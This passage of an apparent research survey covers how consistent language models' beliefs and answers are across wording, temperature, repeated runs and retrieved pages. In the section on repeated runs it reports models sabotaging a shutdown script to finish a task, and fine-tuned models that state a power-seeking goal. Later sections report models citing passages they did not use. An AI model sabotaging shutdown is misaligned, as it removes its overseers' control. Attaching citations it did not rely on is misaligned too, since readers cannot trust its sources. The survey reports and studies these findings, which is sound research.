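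For each case, they asked for 3 judgements of probability and 13 decisions. They then fitted a single number z between 0 and 1 to each case, with the rule

log[P(yes)/P(no)] = α + β log[z/(1 − z)]

for each yes-or-no decision. The constants α and β belong to the question and are the same for every case. Because β is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's 16 answers had little to do with one another, no single number could predict them.

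The researchers inferred z from the probability judgements alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ranked two cases with different answers about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

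Smolin and Wilder also posed the same decision as an instruction to act if the probability exceeded one-third, as a bet that won 2 points or lost 1, and as a warning that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. All three imply the same threshold, but weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Reluctance to gamble might explain why a model turns down a good bet, but not why it bets against its own stated belief, as the models in Pal's study often did.

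### A secret that nobody wrote down

These tests all concern beliefs about something outside the conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model could keep its own choice in mind. In their version of Twenty Questions, a model received ten numbers or ten named things, secretly chose one and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so the question never appeared in the original game.

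The choice changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o named a different item after 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number on every turn. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the software allowed, so random sampling is not the main explanation. GPT-4o's answers to the player didn't contradict one another in these games, so a player would have had no reason to suspect that the choice had changed.

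A person playing the game would remember the choice, but a language model can still pick any item that fits its previous answers unless the text contains the choice. Luo and colleagues found that the models could keep to a target when it was in the text. The game is therefore weak evidence about beliefs such as when a bridge opened, which training stores in parameters that every conversation shares. It does show that a model can talk consistently about "my choice" without having made a lasting one.

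### The dispute over whether models have beliefs

Philosophers disagree about what such evidence proves. Smolin and Wilder start from an interpretationist view that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Researchers therefore don't need to find anything resembling a belief in the activations, and Smolin and Wilder's results would favour attributing beliefs to the most capable models, at least on the kinds of question they tested.

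Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital's risk calculator may turn a patient's age and blood pressure into a score and recommend a test above some threshold. That score predicts everything the calculator does, but few people would conclude that it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could reply that the calculator performs only one task, whereas a rule that Smolin and Wilder fitted to the language models' decisions in two areas, such as kidney disease and social science experiments, also predicted their decisions in a third, such as Werewolf. That makes belief a more useful description of the models than of the calculator, but it doesn't settle how much predictive success is enough to show belief.

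*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* attributes beliefs to the characters that a model plays, an idea it takes from Murray Shanahan. This lets researchers talk about a character's beliefs without claiming that the network has experiences or a mind of its own. Coherent belief is then a trait, like truthfulness or helpfulness, that a model may show more or less consistently. The researchers tested whether models that accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also accepted "Blackbirds have wings". The models, which are now old, did so to varying degrees.

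If the characters a model plays hold the beliefs, the model can give contradictory answers in two conversations without any character contradicting itself. This may be what happens when a user asks a model to defend opposite opinions. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, collected about 115,000 pairs of such requests, for example to explain "why you believe" that sweatshops harm workers and that they benefit them. They scored how consistently each model kept to one position, from 0 to 100. The Claude models scored between 55 and 69, and the GPT models between 11 and 27. On the character view, the GPT models mostly played whichever advocate the user asked for.

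Refusals raise these scores, because Gupta and colleagues gave full marks to a model that declined both requests. But refusals can't explain the whole difference, since Claude Sonnet 4 refused at least one request in only 11% of pairs and still scored 68. The requests concern values rather than facts, so the scores don't measure how stable a model's factual beliefs are.

The character view becomes hard to test if every contradiction counts as a change of character. Its supporters need some sign other than the contradiction itself that the character has changed. In the guessing game, the target changed even though the instructions and the conversation stayed the same.

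Smolin and Wilder's experiment bears on whether a belief belongs to a model as a whole or to a single conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written, so part of what looks like a model's belief belongs to a particular conversation. But an answer given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, as one would expect if the conversations also draw on something they share.

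On a stricter view, gross inconsistency rules out belief. Believing that the Dunmarrow Bridge opened in 1931 requires being ready to deny that it opened in 1932, and to act accordingly. A system that abandons the claim when someone rewords the question lacks that readiness, so it has no belief about the date. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* makes the milder claim that contradictory beliefs would undermine the idea of a model as a coherent character. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that incoherence casts doubt on the interpretationist test's assumption of rationality.

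They reply that people are incoherent too. The participants in the election survey committed the conjunction fallacy in more than half of their judgements of "and" combinations, but it would be odd to conclude that they had no beliefs about the election. A defender of the stricter view could answer that people do much better with simple negations. Imannezhad and colleagues review earlier research in which people's probabilities for a statement and its explicit negation generally added up to nearly 1. Measured by its token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both the statement and its negation in 41% of pairs, which is a more basic failure than the conjunction fallacy.

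However, when the same model wrote out its probabilities, it rejected both in only 2% of pairs. Concluding from the 41% that Qwen has no beliefs about these texts would require explaining why its token probabilities reflect its beliefs better than the probabilities it writes.

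## Repeated runs: how randomness changes the answer

A user normally sees one answer, sampled at random from those the model could have given. Asking the same question many times shows how much the answers vary. This variation depends partly on the model and partly on the temperature, which affects a single answer differently from a set of linked answers.

### What temperature does to a divided belief

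If a model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, the software samples it at temperature T with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared, which turns the 70–30 split over the Dunmarrow Bridge's date into 84–16. At T = 2, the formula takes square roots, and the split becomes 60–40. As T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely date approaches 100%.

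In the example of the three authors who rank places A, B and C differently, an ideal model gives "A is north of B", "B is north of C" and "C is north of A" a probability of 2/3 each. Suppose a user asks about each statement in a separate conversation, and the model answers "yes" with probability p at the chosen temperature. Two runs of the same question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The three answers form a contradictory cycle if they are all "yes" or all "no", which happens with probability p³ + (1 − p)³.

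| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Two runs of one question disagree | Three answers form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature makes each answer more repeatable but the set of answers less consistent. The chance of a cycle is p³ + (1 − p)³, which equals 1 − 3p(1 − p), so each percentage-point drop in disagreement between runs raises it by 1.5 points. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either, since even completely random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

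This happens only because the model's most probable answers contradict one another. Suppose instead that two authors rank the places A, B, C and the third ranks them C, B, A. The model then gives a probability of 2/3 to each of "A is north of B", "B is north of C" and "A is north of C", which can all be true. The chance of contradictory answers is p(1 − p), which falls from 22% at T = 1 to 16% at T = 0.5 and approaches zero as T does. A tester can therefore lower the temperature to find out why answers contradict one another. If the contradictions disappear, they came from random sampling, and if they become more frequent, they came from the model's most probable answers.

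### Twenty answers to each question

A model can give different answers on different runs without contradicting itself. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, identify two other causes. One is ambiguity, where a question has several reasonable readings and the model adopts different ones on different runs. For example, some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their task, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

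The other cause is indifference. If a model has no preference but has to choose which country's citizens to save, weak associations may determine its answer. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell added a neutral option to such comparisons, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions designed to exclude both causes. Each has either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. In one, a user who has had four beers in two hours wants to hear that it's fine to drive home. Others ask whether it's okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet, which tools the model has, or whether it would copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. The model answers in its own words, so it can also reply that a question is unclear or that it has no preference, and twenty such replies would count as perfectly consistent.

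The researchers asked each question 20 times, mostly at the models' default settings. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the replies into groups, separating any two that no single agent could sincerely stand behind. If pₖ is the share of replies in group k, the score for a question is the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

The exponential of the entropy H gives an effective number of positions. Twenty compatible replies count as 1 position, an even split between two groups as 2, and a split of 19 to 1 as 1.22.

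The 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 positions. All 20 replies to a question were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model, so even the most consistent model gave incompatible replies to about ten questions.

This result is good partly because the test was built to flag only glaring contradictions, and its instructions told the judge that "no contradiction" was a common and valid verdict. The questions also concern safety advice, values and the model's description of itself, which developers address directly in post-training. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the frontier models. None of the six categories of question covers disputed facts, so a model could do well on this test and still give one date for a bridge in 70% of runs and another in 30%. Twenty runs can also miss rare answers. An answer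 that comes up 1% of the time would be absent from all 20 runs in 82% of cases.

### Why narrow training produces contradictions

Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had each been trained further on one narrow kind of example. One was trained on code with undisclosed security flaws, another on tasks answered by exploiting the stated measure of success, and a third on harmless personal details that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for a misaligned AI.

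These models contradicted themselves far more often. The one trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question. In 20 replies to a question about who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

When the model trained on insecure code was asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, its answer in one run was that it sought power, and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. The researchers suspect that the original model's strong tendency towards safe behaviour remains active alongside the new tendencies. If so, narrow training leaves a mixture of characters, and random sampling determines which one answers.

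The characters may not be coherent either. Earlier researchers reported that the model trained on Hitler's biography had adopted his persona, because it gave his details when asked about itself. Graham and colleagues found that the model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" The training seems to have made Hitler a likely answer to many questions without giving the model a stable identity.

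Damage to the models' general abilities can explain only some of the contradictions. Two of the least consistent models lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, but most of the others lost nothing. Adding written reasoning to the training examples lowered the average entropy by 0.16 to 0.33, but the models were still much less consistent than the frontier models. For models trained on politically slanted answers to economics questions, mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples restored their original consistency. This suggests that narrow training data affects consistency, but the researchers ran only a few trials and did not try the mixture on most of the other models.

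The judge was a Claude model grading other Claude models, so it may have been biased. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller judge, agreed with it on 92% of sets about whether the replies contained one position or several. A method that compared the replies by numerical similarity, with no language model as judge, also split 95% of the sets that the main judge had split into several positions.

In a further test, the researchers asked 20 mostly factual questions in three framings, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. They ran each framing 20 times, so they could separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. When a model's answers varied much, they varied several times as much within a single framing as between framings.

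### Stable scores, changing answers

A model's overall test score can stay almost constant while its individual answers change. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) gave open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as answered consistently if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. The table gives some of their results on a general knowledge test with four options per question.

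| Model | Consistent, T = 0.3 | Consistent, T = 1 | Correct when consistent, T = 0.3 | Correct when consistent, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before post-training | 53% | 11% | 81% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 50% | 73% | 86% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 34% | 55% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 81% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 87% | 84% | 88% |

At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered only half of the questions consistently across runs. Its score averaged 61.6%, but typically varied by only 0.3 percentage points between runs, because the answers it got right by chance roughly balanced those it got wrong by chance.

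The last two columns show that consistent answers were less reliable at low temperature. When this model gave the same answer nine or ten times at T = 1, it was right 86% of the time. At T = 0.3, that fell to 73%, because the lower temperature had turned many mild preferences into ten identical answers. The 70-billion-parameter models were consistent on nearly every question, but Llama 3.3 70B repeated a wrong answer on 16% to 18% of them. In most of these trials, the models could write only three tokens, so they had no room to reason before choosing.

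Current models are more consistent, but their answers still vary between runs. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports on 270 security and privacy questions, each asked ten times. Qwen 3 answered 90% of them consistently, and GPT 5.5 and Llama 4 each answered 97% consistently. The threshold was lenient, since a question counted as consistent if its answers were more likely to support one another than to conflict. The inconsistent answers included contradictory explanations of what HTTPS, the encryption used by most websites, protects.

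Two models with similar scores on one run can also differ greatly in reliability. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), the uncertainty ranges of GPT-6-Astra's and GPT-6-Sol's first-run scores overlapped, so that run alone could not show which model was more reliable. Over three runs, GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while GPT-6-Sol failed nine of them at least once.

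### Whether larger models are noisier

Hägele and co-authors reported in 2026 that the share of a model's error due to random variation grows as models become larger and reason for longer. Graham and colleagues dispute the measure behind this result. Let g be the share of a model's answers to a question that are correct, and m the share that match its most common answer. For multiple-choice questions, the measure is approximately

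(1 − m)/(1 − g).

If the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the result is 1, however rarely the model gives a different answer. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore gets the maximum incoherence score. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once scores only 0.125.

As a model improves, it gives fewer consistently wrong answers, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes are occasional errors on questions it usually gets right. The ratio can therefore rise even if the answers become steadier. Graham and colleagues tested this on three families of open models, using the hardest fifth of a standard knowledge test. The largest model in each family changed its answer between runs less often than the smallest. Hägele's measure may still describe which kind of error remains, but it doesn't measure consistency across repeated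 runs.

### Why temperature zero still varies

At a temperature of zero, the software makes no random draw, yet hosted models often give different replies to identical requests. The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

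In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He argues that the order of the additions varies mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the order depends on how busy the server is. Other users' text doesn't leak into the reply, but their requests can change how the numbers round. The variation is commonly attributed to the many cores of a graphics processor finishing their work at unpredictable times, but repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result each time.

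Horace He asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference was not a contradiction. When He changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which the model's calculations added numbers, all 1,000 responses were identical.

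Exact repeatability makes a server slower. In He's speed test with a smaller model, the time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a similar mode to SGLang, a program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request requiring such a mode can cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, so providers might not switch it on for everyone.

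Like server load, reusing stored calculations for text the server has already processed can change the order of the additions, because it changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this reuse. The researchers sent every request alone, which kept the batch size at one.

Rounding matters most when a model has more than one plausible next token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran open models 50 times per set-up and recorded their token probabilities. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly varied, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most. The pattern was similar across four models from different companies and four types of processor.

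The explanation lies in how the software calculates probabilities. A model first gives each token a score, called a logit. With only two candidate tokens, the first has probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is its logit minus the other token's. A small error δ in d changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbed the logits by similar amounts whatever the probability. But p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and only 0.01 when p is 0.99. An error of 0.1 in d would move a probability of 70% by about two percentage points, but one of 99% by only a tenth of a point.

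Fu and colleagues expect this to have a noticeable effect on sampled text too. For a single token, though, a shift of two percentage points is small when sampling already gives 30% of users the other answer. At temperature zero, a shift matters only if it changes which token is most probable. In the bridge model, 1931 leads by 0.85 in logits, so an error of 0.1 would not change the answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny error is enough to change that word and everything that follows.

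A changed reply at temperature zero thus usually means there was a near tie somewhere in the text. Longer replies contain more tokens, and so more chances of a near tie, so models that write out long reasoning are more vulnerable. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, asked 38 models to solve graduate economics problems five times each at temperature zero. On average, the final answer changed about twice in every three sets of five runs. When he added an irrelevant passage to the problems, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. The answers of models that reason by default also became slightly less stable, whereas models with no reasoning mode repeated their answers slightly more often, even though more of those answers were wrong.

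Some models, however, ignore the temperature setting or don't offer one. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini don't let users change it. Akimitsu sent his requests through a gateway that forwards them to other companies, and such a service may drop a setting that a model doesn't support. Some of the variation he recorded among reasoning models could therefore come from ordinary sampling.

### Voting over samples and measuring disagreement

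Variation between runs can also be useful. One technique, usually called self-consistency (another meaning of "consistency"), samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. If the bridge model answers five times, the probability that most of its answers are 1931 is 84%, compared with 70% for a single answer. If the model instead gave the correct year only 30% of the time, voting would reduce the chance of a correct answer to 16%.

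Voting on linked questions one by one has the same side effect as lowering the temperature. With five votes on each of the three questions about A, B and C, the chance of a "yes" rises from 67% to 79%, and the chance of a cycle from 33% to 50%. It would be safer to have the model produce a complete ranking in each run and then take a vote among the rankings, since each ranking is consistent.

The gains from voting depend on whether a model's mistakes vary from run to run. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, majority votes over five answers raised the scores of small models by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points on 1,037 questions. For one model with 7 billion parameters, voting corrected 98 answers but made 58 correct ones wrong. Voting made almost no difference for frontier models, because they gave the same answer all five times on 89%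 to 95% of the questions, and when they were wrong, they usually repeated the same mistake. It corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers.

Semantic entropy uses disagreement between sampled answers as a warning. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) summarises the method as grouping the answers by meaning and then measuring the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0.61 for the 70–30 bridge model and zero for a model that always gives the same date. Graham and colleagues describe their own score as closely related, although their judge groups answers by compatibility rather than by shared meaning. For example, "in the early 1930s" is compatible with "1931" but does not mean the same thing.

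High entropy suggests that an answer may be wrong, but low entropy doesn't show that it is right, since a model that knew only the guidebook's date would also have zero entropy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they took at most two different sequences of actions across runs, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. Task difficulty explains part of this relationship, which reversed on hard tasks for three of the four models tested. Some apparent errors were correct answers in a different form, but about 70% of the consistently wrong cases were real mistakes.

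### Whether to keep the randomness

Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical output the main goal. A single fixed reply hides how uncertain the model is and prevents voting over different lines of reasoning. It can also hide rare but dangerous replies from safety testers. If one reply in a hundred reveals how to make a weapon, a tester who sees only the most probable reply will miss it.

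Reproducibility across repeated runs can mean three things. Bitwise determinism means that every run produces exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means that the proportions of different answers stay the same, even if individual answers differ. Semantic stability requires only that the meaning or outcome stays the same. One proposal is that developers should aim for the last two and reserve bitwise determinism for tasks such as debugging and audits.

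The safety argument applies mainly to models that companies deploy with sampling. If the deployed model always gave its most probable reply, the tester and the users would see much the same distribution of replies. Companies also have reasons to want repeatable answers. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that in many countries, giving different answers to customers who ask the same question may count as deception or discrimination.

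He's fix removes only the variation due to rounding, so a developer can still sample. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates this variation from the variation due to sampling. A fixed seed, the starting number for the random draws, makes sampling repeatable, but repeatable calculations also require software whose results don't depend on the batch. With both, an auditor could reproduce any single reply exactly and use different seeds to see the whole distribution of replies.

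It also matters whether sampling reveals a divided belief or creates an error. When the bridge model gives 1932 on three runs in ten, the variation reflects a split that the model learned from its training text. But suppose a model does a 200-step calculation and gives the right token a probability of 99.5% at each step. Greedy decoding would get every step right, while sampling would do so only 37% of the time, and the wrong results wouldn't reflect any belief in a different total.

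High temperatures make such slips much more common. If the correct token has a probability of 90% and each of 100 absurd tokens has a probability of 0.1%, sampling picks an absurd token 10% of the time at T = 1 and 77% of the time at T = 2.

The wrong answers help to tell the two cases apart. A divided belief tends to produce the same rival answer repeatedly, while slips usually produce different wrong answers. The tester can also ask the model directly about the rival answer. A model that has learned both dates should give "The bridge opened in 1932" a probability of around 30%, but a model that merely slipped while writing the year should reject it.

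Nucleus sampling can remove many slips without hiding the larger disagreements. It ranks the tokens by probability and draws only from the smallest top-ranked group whose total exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 80%, only the correct token is left at each step of the calculation, so the slips disappear. The bridge model still gives both dates, because 1931 alone reaches only 70%. If the split were 85–15, the same threshold would remove 1932, and repeated runs would never show that the model had also learned that date.

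## Experiments on how models use and cite a page

If a model has learned contradictory dates for the opening of the Dunmarrow Bridge, a page from the county archive might settle the question, but only if the model receives the page and uses it. The system searches and selects a few passages, and the model reads them, writes a sentence and attaches a citation. Any of these steps can introduce a mismatch between the claim and the page.

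### From the search to the footnote

A system that relies on its memory may never search. *BlindToChange* (2026) points out that an agent must first recognize that its memory may be out of date, whereas most experiments supply the new information directly. When the system does search, many of the results may be useless. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites earlier findings that about 70% of the passages from a commercial search engine lacked the answer, and that searches for 57.2% of real questions returned web paragraphs that contradicted one another. A search for the bridge might return the archive, the guidebook and several pages about nearby parking. If the software passes only the top few results to the model, the archive's page may not be among them.

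The model then has to read the passages and choose between them and its memory. Most of the experiments begin at this step. The model can also make mistakes in writing, for example by turning "probably opened in 1931" into "opened in 1931". *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had open models turn lists of facts into sentences, and found that contradicting the models' memory had only a mild effect on such mistakes. With Kimi K3 as the judge, sentences based on false facts scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those based on true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the difference was three to four times larger.

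Finally, the model may write the correct date and attach the wrong page, or a page that it did not use.

### When the page contradicts the model's memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave six open models 800 questions with five retrieved passages each. When a number, usually a date, appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory.

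The models usually gave the date in the passage rather than the one in their memory. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave the remembered date in 1.2% of the cases that the test could decide, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so in 13.3%. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. The models gave the remembered date more often when the false date was far from the true one. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the dates were two to five years apart and 17.6% when they were 120 to 200 years apart.

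The researchers' first figures were about twice as high because they had edited the passages but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore give the year as 2029 in the text, and a model that took 2016 from the title counted as answering from memory. Other experiments that swap names or numbers may have the same fault.

In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false number from the page along with the number from its training and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the page, although they are far more useful to a reader than the false number alone. The smaller Qwen models almost never gave such answers.

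### What tips the balance

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models by placing a falsehood such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about the same fact. Larger models tended to rely more on their memory, partly because small models knew fewer of the facts. Several small models could not name the author of any book in the test, even when no falsehood came before the question. The trend with size also varied between model families. Post-training generally made the Qwen3 models rely less on their memory, but made the Ministral-3 Instruct models rely on it more.

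When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-line falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models gave the false answer a higher probability, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. The wording of the question could have a much larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, changing from a question-and-answer format to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted the share of remembered answers by 95 points, although the paper's abstract puts the largest such shift at 80. An irrelevant paragraph about plant cells, inserted between the falsehood and the question, raised one Pythia model's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate in some other model families. A single test with one wording is therefore weak evidence of whether a model generally answers from memory or from the page.

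The phrasing of a falsehood also affects how persuasive it is to a model. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on 3,462 falsehoods, each phrased in 19 ways. Appeals to an authority and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than average. Statements that London "might be" the capital, or that the user's brother believes it is, were less persuasive. Trusting an authority over someone's brother is reasonable, but a command adds no evidence. The falsehoods came from a user rather than a web page, though a page can also be written in any of these styles.

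All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five larger models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one condition, the model saw a false sentence and then the question. In another, it first answered from memory, and the user then wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and asked again. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer, with results for the second condition grouped by how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page.

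| Model | False sentence first | After answering, least-visited third | After answering, most-visited third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

The first condition is closer to ordinary retrieval, and there four of the five models accepted nearly every falsehood.

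The models were less likely to adopt a source's claim after they had already given an answer, especially on famous subjects. This may partly reflect whether they could answer correctly on their own. Without any document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so a model that changed its answer about an obscure film may often have been replacing a wrong one. The phrase "New source disagrees" also drew attention to the conflict, which the first condition did not do.

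Instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, they followed the document almost every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate at which they followed it fell to between 6% and 12% for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. Gemini, which rarely departed from the document in the other conditions, was evidently able to do so when told to.

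It is less clear whether models resist a page more when it contradicts them on a changeable fact than on a settled one. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicts resistance better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity predicted resistance, while the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry did not. But his questions concern settled facts, such as who directed a film, and a film's entry can be edited many times without its director changing.

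Differences in design also help explain why early experiments seemed to contradict one another. In 2021, Longpre and co-authors swapped names in existing passages and found that models still gave the answer they had memorized about 47% of the time. Xie and co-authors later used fluent passages written to contradict the models' memory, and models followed about 96% of them. Xu and colleagues suggest in their survey that swapping names makes a passage less coherent, which would make models less likely to follow it.

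Language models do not seem to have a simple internal switch between memory and the page. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) identified the four attention heads in a small Gemma model that pushed it most strongly towards a one-line falsehood. When the falsehood came in a coherent paragraph instead, two of the four pushed the model towards the remembered answer.

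### Citations to pages that the model did not use

A model that answers from memory can still cite a source. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, between 89% and 100% of answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore did not indicate whether a number came from memory or from the passages.

The researchers tried to find these cases with a common automatic check, in which a classifier judges whether a passage implies the claim. The classifier gave nearly the same scores to answers from memory and answers from the passages. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That holds when the page agrees with the model's memory. But in their experiment, the edit had removed the remembered number from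 every passage, so a careful reader could have seen that the cited passage did not support the claim. The classifier failed there because it was bad at noticing a wrong number.

The editing test also misses some answers from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested numbers without seeing any passages, and in 191 of those cases it switched to the false number after the edit. The passages could therefore change its answer, but it may still have taken some of the original 191 answers from memory. The rates of 1.2% to 15.7% measure how often models answered from memory when the page contradicted it, and exclude cases where they used memory and the page agreed.

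Deleting a passage is a less informative test than editing it. If the model still answers 1931 without the archive page, it may have found the date in another passage or remembered it, so the result doesn't show which source it used the first time. Abbas and colleagues got better results by comparing the model's probabilities for the number with and without the passages, but this mainly identified numbers that the model already knew. At best, 45% of the answers this method flagged actually came from memory.

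Khan and Bhuyan tested what makes a model cite a passage. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

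They repeated this with questions from four datasets, each time adding the words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim. The model switched its citation to that passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on the three datasets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on the fourth, which is based on other web pages. The added words must have caused the change, because with greedy decoding the model returns to its original citation when they are removed. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall.

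This method comes from Wallat and colleagues, who tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed for answering with retrieved documents. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the copied words reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers, so the 57% is not directly comparable with the later figures.

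Khan and Bhuyan also show why such rates need a comparison without the added words. When they altered passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence, it cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its new answer. The model had cited all of these passages before the change, so the high rate is not strong evidence of unfaithful citation.

A citation that moves is unfaithful, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory. It may have read about Ledger in the right passage and cited the wrong one.

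### What makes a model add a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it a short document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" or a similar sentence about something else, and asked for the capital of Uganda. After the answer, the model could either start a citation with an opening bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers copied activations between the two runs to see which ones changed its preference.

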